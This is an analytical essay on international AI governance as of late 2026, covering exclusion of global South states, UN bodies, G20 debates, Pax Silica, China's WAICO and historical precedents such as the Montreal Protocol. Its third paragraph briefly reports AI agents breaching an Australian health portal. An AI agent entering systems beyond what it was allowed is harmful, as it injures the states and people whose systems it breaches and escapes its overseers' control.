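In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, all from outside the UN, and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them. Only seven states had joined all seven, and no state outside the G7 could have done so because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count is two years old, but it shows how few governments had taken part in writing the early texts. Most of those left out were in the global South.

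These 118 states have 61% of the votes in the UN General Assembly, so they could block a new AI institution there if they all voted against it. They also know how people use AI in their own languages and which answers would cause harm in their countries. The joint testing exercises lacked this knowledge for several languages. Some of these states have land and electricity for data centres, which matter little to a testing agreement but could help a company hide a forbidden training run.

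AI can harm a state whether or not it has an AI industry. According to Mitk, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge described the breach of an Australian health portal by OpenAI's agents as a cybercrime against a state. Australia has a safety institute and close intelligence ties with Washington, but a poorer country might never learn whose agent had entered its systems and would have little prospect of compensation. The promise in the Paris text to clarify liability across borders could help such countries more than anything else in it, although Sierra Leone, the poorest state at the meeting, did not sign.

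*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September, asks governments to make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. It also warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The original signatories were 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, though news reports often say 22 countries. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states represented, and there were none from Latin America. As Hindustan Times points out, the declaration creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

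The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025 in which these states have a place. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel needs these experts because its own members have no right to examine unreleased models.

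The Assembly scheduled the first meetings of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue has no power to impose rules. A small state can raise a complaint there about a foreign company's AI agent, but it depends on the company's own government to act.

### Does a wider voice slow agreement?

Countries including South Africa, Brazil and India want a say in what AI is for as well as in how to prevent disasters, and this demand was prominent at the G20 summit in Johannesburg. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, they insisted that trustworthy rules for data, ethical guidelines and public digital infrastructure were necessary for development. The leaders' declaration also called for help for countries at the margins of the digital economy.

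Fairness is one reason to include other states, since a state should not have to bear a risk that others chose for it. A government that had no part in writing a rule also has less reason to enforce it, and may sell electricity to a developer that wants to escape the rule.

One argument against including many states is that agreement becomes harder as members are added. Suppose every member can veto a text, and each has a 2% chance of doing so independently of the others. Twenty members would then agree about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), but 193 would agree only about 2% of the time (0.98¹⁹³). Members without technical staff may also need months to study a proposal. They may ask for concessions such as chips or money in return for support, which can turn talks on a short text about testing into a long negotiation about development.

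Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, proposed a UN institution but said he would also be glad if the G7 and the British G20 presidency took up the subject, because the UN is large and those groups are more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, prefers a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN's name.

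Supporters of giving more states a say can answer that this does not require giving each one a veto. The General Assembly can decide by vote, and a smaller group can consult outsiders before it decides. Recent delays have also had little to do with small states. The French plan for the G7 involved seven rich countries and stalled because of the largest, while the scientific panel of the UN, which has 193 members, published its first brief in September. The comparison is too generous to the UN, though, because the brief did not oblige any government to act.

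Consultation without a vote may have no effect, because a core group can hold a hearing and still keep its draft. To prevent this, the G20 could publish the Manchester draft several months before the summit, accept comments from any UN member and explain in writing why it rejected the main ones. Britain has set aside a year for the negotiations, so this need not delay the signing.

Many states would also need help to use such a right. A ministry with no AI specialists cannot judge whether a proposed test would detect fraud in its main language. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, which could begin to help if it included training local evaluators as well as sending them British results. But Britain wants its own Compact adopted, so it is not a neutral adviser, and the scientific panel or a regional institute would give better advice on the text itself.

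## Are many separate coalitions better than one broad agreement?

Governments are trying both approaches. The network of safety institutes deals only with testing, and Pax Silica mainly with the supply chain. Burnham, by contrast, wants the whole G20 to accept one set of principles, and Finland and Norway want a UN institution for frontier AI. A coalition formed for a single issue can choose its members to suit that issue, while a broad agreement covers several issues, so its members can trade a concession on one for a benefit on another.

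### Speed, fit, secrecy and survival

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues make the fullest case for separate coalitions in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They were replying partly to Guterres and OpenAI's founders, who had called for a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute information if one hub fails.

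Supporters of separate coalitions argue mainly that a small group of states can act sooner than a large one. The G7 took up AI in 2016, before most national governments did. The OECD turned that work into principles, which 44 countries came to support and the G20 used for its own declaration. In 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers, and 49 more governments then joined a group that supports it. Kerry and colleagues describe this as building outward from a core in concentric circles.

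The principles and the code required little of governments, so they are weak evidence of how fast a coalition could agree on more demanding commitments. Small groups can also get stuck, as the G7 did over the French plan for joint testing. Leaving out the states that would object probably saves more time than keeping the group small.

Kerry and colleagues also argue that each issue needs its own partners. Guardrails for military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. Giving poorer countries access to AI requires governments, development banks, charities and companies from every region, so Kerry and colleagues would have the UN, a universal body, organise that part of their network.

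A broad organisation can also give its members different roles. The IAEA has a board of 35 states that makes many decisions for a much larger membership, and its inspectors do not show one member's confidential data to the others. But its founders had to negotiate those arrangements before it could start work, while a coalition that invites only the states it needs can skip most of that negotiation.

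Secrecy is another reason to keep groups small. Suppose each member has a 3% chance per year of leaking a secret weapons test. A group of five would then have a 14% chance of a leak within a year (1 − 0.97⁵), and a group of 27 would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.97²⁷). Separate coalitions provide this protection only if states that belong to several keep the work apart. A government that tests models with Britain and does research with China would have to separate the two teams inside its ministries, and its partners could not easily check that it had.

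Finally, Kerry and colleagues say that a network has no single point of failure. Suppose that agreements on warnings, testing, standards and research each have a 30% chance of collapsing in a crisis. If one treaty covers all four, the chance of losing them all is 30%. If there are four treaties that fail independently, that chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But an average of 2.8 agreements survive in both cases. If the agreements are useful only in combination, separate treaties are worse, because all four survive only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time, compared with 70% for the single treaty.

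Warnings and research gain the most from separate agreements because they would still be useful if all other cooperation failed. A limit on development gains the least because it needs common definitions, evaluation and verification at the same time. Separate agreements may also fail together, since a serious quarrel between Washington and Beijing could end several at once.

### What is lost between coalitions

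In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew lessons from the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They found that a central body would have more political power and waste less effort, but could be slow, hard to reform and unable to attract members if its rules were strict. They warn that being stuck with a badly designed central body could be worse than having many scattered ones.

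When issues are split among separate agreements, the stronger agreements can constrain the weaker ones. The World Trade Organization is much stronger than the many separate environmental treaties, and negotiators of some of those treaties left out trade penalties for fear of breaking its rules. Agreements on AI supply chains could dominate agreements on AI safety in the same way, because they are backed by chips, minerals and contracts.

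States can also choose the forum where they have to commit to the least. In autumn 2026 the United States resisted the French plan in the G7 and did not sign the Paris Call, but it won the G20's support for its own light-touch principles. If a single body had considered all three texts, American officials would at least have had to defend their positions on all of them there.

Cihon and his co-authors see some benefit in forum shopping, because it lets states leave a blocked negotiation. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, Canada quickly led a group of willing states to a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have announced their withdrawal because they face a renewed threat of Russian invasion. A limit on AI that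 left out China or the United States would have the same weakness, since members could abandon it if the outsider became more threatening.

Definitions can also differ, even within one coalition. The San Francisco Declaration refers to "super intelligence" supply chains, and a footnote in the text published by Tulsa Today explains that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence, but gives no meaning for the others. This does little harm in a political statement. But if two coalitions defined an AI incident differently, nobody could add up their reports, and a government in both would have to decide which rule applied.

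Kerry and colleagues reply that separate bodies often converge without a central authority. By 2023 researchers had found about 200 sets of AI ethics principles, many of which shared the same values. But agreeing that AI should be "trustworthy" is easier than agreeing on when a company must report a failure. Kerry and colleagues accept that differing national rules can let companies choose the weakest and cause a race to the bottom. They look to international standards bodies to prevent this and cite a British count of 254 AI standards published or in preparation, though having so many standards could also add to the problem.

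Each new forum also needs staff. The San Francisco Declaration alone led to proposals for five working groups. If a state sent two specialists to each group, and two more to a separate body for each of the other six issue areas, it would need 22. That is more than half the staff of the EU's AI evaluation unit in August 2026, and most governments have far fewer specialists.

Coalitions can reduce this burden without merging. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, on hazardous waste and chemicals, have separate memberships but share a secretariat and hold their conferences back to back, so one delegation can attend all three on the same trip. AI coalitions could copy this arrangement cheaply, although a small ministry would still need people who understood each subject. *Internationale Politik* supports flexible coalitions but adds that governments should not neglect formal organisations,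 many of which need reform as their budgets shrink. Formal organisations may be the only places where a state with few diplomats can follow every issue.

### A bargain that needs two issues

Separate coalitions also make it harder to trade one issue for another. Suppose a middle power would gain from shared computing power and medical AI but lose from a limit on development, while the other members would gain from the limit but lose from the sharing. A broad agreement could include both, so that each side accepts a loss on one issue in return for a gain on the other.

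| What the states agree on | Gain to the middle power | Gain to the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits only | 6 | −3 |
| The limit only | −4 | 5 |
| Both together | 2 | 2 |

The middle power accepts the limit and the shared benefits together, because it gains 6 from the benefits and loses 4 from the limit. If separate coalitions handle the two issues, it will join the one that shares benefits and refuse the limit. The other members expect this, so they don't offer to share anything. Neither side gains anything, although each would have gained 2 from the combined agreement.

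The coalitions could restore the bargain by making membership of one a condition of membership of the other. The sharing of benefits would then end if the limit collapsed, so the members would give up some of the resilience that separate coalitions are meant to provide. Linking would not be enough if the middle power stood to lose 7 by accepting the limit, because it would then refuse the package too. A government that learns it can trade its consent for benefits may also start to demand benefits for things it would have done anyway, such as warning others of an accident.

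Trade talks have shown both the strength and the weakness of package deals. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, governments had to accept or reject the results as a whole. Developing countries took on strict rules for patents and copyright, partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods. The next round began in 2001 with the same all-or-nothing rule and stalled for years. In 2013 governments took customs procedures out of the package and agreed on them separately, because nearly everyone gained from getting goods across borders faster.

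Incident warnings are like customs procedures because each side benefits without any payment. A limit on development is more like the patent rules, because many states would want something in return for accepting it.

### Did Pax Silica harm the safety talks?

The clearest recent test came in November 2026, when the United States strengthened a coalition aimed partly at China the same week it discussed AI safety with China. The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technology broadly, to include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage.

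The proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. Only the last seems likely to deal with the safety of the models themselves. The signatories also agreed to jointly list critical technologies and supply chains that need greater protection from China's influence, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*.

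Pax Silica has moved quickly. In June, Helberg called it an "action platform" and contrasted it with an international bureaucracy, according to NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. The United States promised $50 million for a system to speed up trusted shipments, starting with goods that pass through Panama. But the November declaration is not binding and provides no money or factories, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*. The European Commission had reservations about the declaration's vague definitions and how it might affect the EU's freedom to regulate. Neither the Commission nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, appears to have signed by early December.

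The US Commerce Department's new chip rule dates from 15 November, the same day as the declaration, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

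The rule was aimed mainly at China, but it also affects members of the coalition. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, with some exceptions. Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status open to designers in many other countries, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. All three states had just signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet the coalition's leading member still imposed new restrictions on them.

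China repeated its objection to exclusive groupings but did not cancel the summit. The day after the signing was announced, Mao Ning said the two governments were still in contact about the summit, according to VOA. It went ahead, and Bessent later reported an agreement on human involvement in military AI.

Other signatories also kept talking to China. Within days, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

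The safety talks therefore did not visibly suffer, which is modest evidence that talks on one issue can continue despite a dispute over another. But the incident channel had still not opened by early December, and nobody can tell whether the chip rule delayed it. Trump and Xi also had reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI.

The two tracks were not really independent either. According to WilmerHale, the announcement of the chip rule described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. One department can evidently restrict a rival and negotiate with it in the same week, but a change of policy or personnel there could affect both the rule and the talks.

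### China's organisation and the risk of two blocs

China proposed its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and it will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

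Eight more states signed the agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The total has since reached 38. Not all are full members yet, because states also have to ratify the agreement. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that a Chinese spokesman said China was the first to ratify it.

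It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the starting date, but Russia's decree approving the agreement took effect on the same day, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. The organisation has nonetheless held its first meeting, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

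WAICO covers many subjects. Its members are supposed to share technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. Safety is one of its stated aims, but most of this work concerns development. This focus may suit members with little AI industry. It could also support the kind of bargain described above, if China offered technology in return for safety commitments.

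At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's 38 signatories are only about a fifth of the UN's members, but it shows that a formal organisation with a wide remit can start quickly. China took a year to get from proposal to signature, partly because it did not need US agreement.

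Washington has considered making states choose between the two groups. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. The draft, described in Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, warned that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only state known to have joined both.

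China replied that it opposed "forcing countries to take sides" (Sajid, 2026, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*). That same week, its foreign minister was in Jakarta asking Indonesia to strongly support WAICO. Some American allies are uneasy too. France has called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

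The case for separate coalitions assumes that a state can choose different partners for different issues. Pax Silica has 26 signatories by The Standard's count. If Kazakhstan is still the only one that has also joined WAICO, the two groups have 63 signatories between them and only one in common. But three of the six governments that signed the Paris Call are also in Pax Silica. Pax Silica and WAICO, the two great powers' coalitions, are therefore much closer to being rival blocs than the middle powers' coalitions are.

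The new American chip rule may push Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia further from the United States. All three have signed the WAICO agreement, and the rule's licence requirement covers them. The American government cited the risk of smuggling, and there is no evidence that it was punishing them for joining WAICO. But their governments may suspect that it was, and WAICO gives them an alternative that promises access to technology.

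### Three small groups that grew

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven suppliers started meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They agreed on export guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978. The group held no general meeting after that until 1991, when inspectors were discovering how much imported equipment Iraq had used in its secret weapons programme. In 1992 the members added controls on dual-use goods.

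The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. Exporters had reason to join because members write the rules and have a better reputation as trading partners. Buyers were under pressure to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, since from 1992 members generally sold nuclear supplies only to states that did. Even so, the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a network that sold equipment for making bomb fuel, using companies in Dubai and Malaysia. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the members also exempted India from the inspection rule.

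Pax Silica resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group in trying to control a supply chain, but the Soviet Union helped found the nuclear group, whereas China is the main target of Pax Silica. The two superpowers already had the bomb and agreed that other states should not get it, whereas Washington and Beijing are still competing to build the strongest AI. The nuclear group could also rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Someone who steals an AI model can also copy it any number of times, which is impossible with a centrifuge.

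The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent for bringing in reluctant states. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had pressed for controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the protocol in 1987. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them or buying their products that contained CFCs. States that stayed out would therefore lose markets as more countries joined.

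The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help cover those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. The protocol began with a narrow subject and a limited group, but it needed a bargain over money and technology to become universal. Its history therefore supports starting small, but not keeping benefits and limits in separate agreements.

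One of the Montreal Protocol's rules would work badly for AI. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases it controlled, so the first members would not be the only ones making sacrifices. If an AI treaty applied the same threshold to the world's compute, the United States and ten states with no AI industry could bring it into force without China. A better rule would name the states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

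Giving up CFCs was also much easier than giving up advanced AI would be. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and no country lost a military advantage. Customs officers could look for canisters at ports, although smugglers got some through. Border checks would not stop people from using an AI model hosted in another country over the internet. Few states could afford to stop trading with China.

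The Financial Action Task Force shows how a small group can spread a standard without a treaty. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members and issued forty recommendations a year later. By 2023 it had 40 members, including China, India and two regional organisations. More than 200 countries and territories had committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

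The Financial Action Task Force's strongest tool is a public list. In 2000 it named 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Governments changed their laws to get off the list, and Russia and Israel went on to join the task force. The list was empty by 2006. Banks treat customers from a listed country as risky, so the penalty works even if no government imposes sanctions. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimate that being on even the milder of the current lists reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

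The task force has had less success against powerful states. Its members suspended Russia in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not then blacklist it. They have also made many countries follow rules that those countries had no part in writing, and states outside the AI coalitions would probably resent this just as much.

An AI coalition could publish a similar list of states that let companies hide large training runs or resell smuggled chips. It would first need an agreed way to judge compliance, and companies willing to act on the list as banks do in finance. Cloud providers are the obvious candidates, because they know who rents their computers and could refuse customers from a listed state. The November chip rule already gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are, but it is an American regulation, and other governments have no vote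 on whom it restricts.
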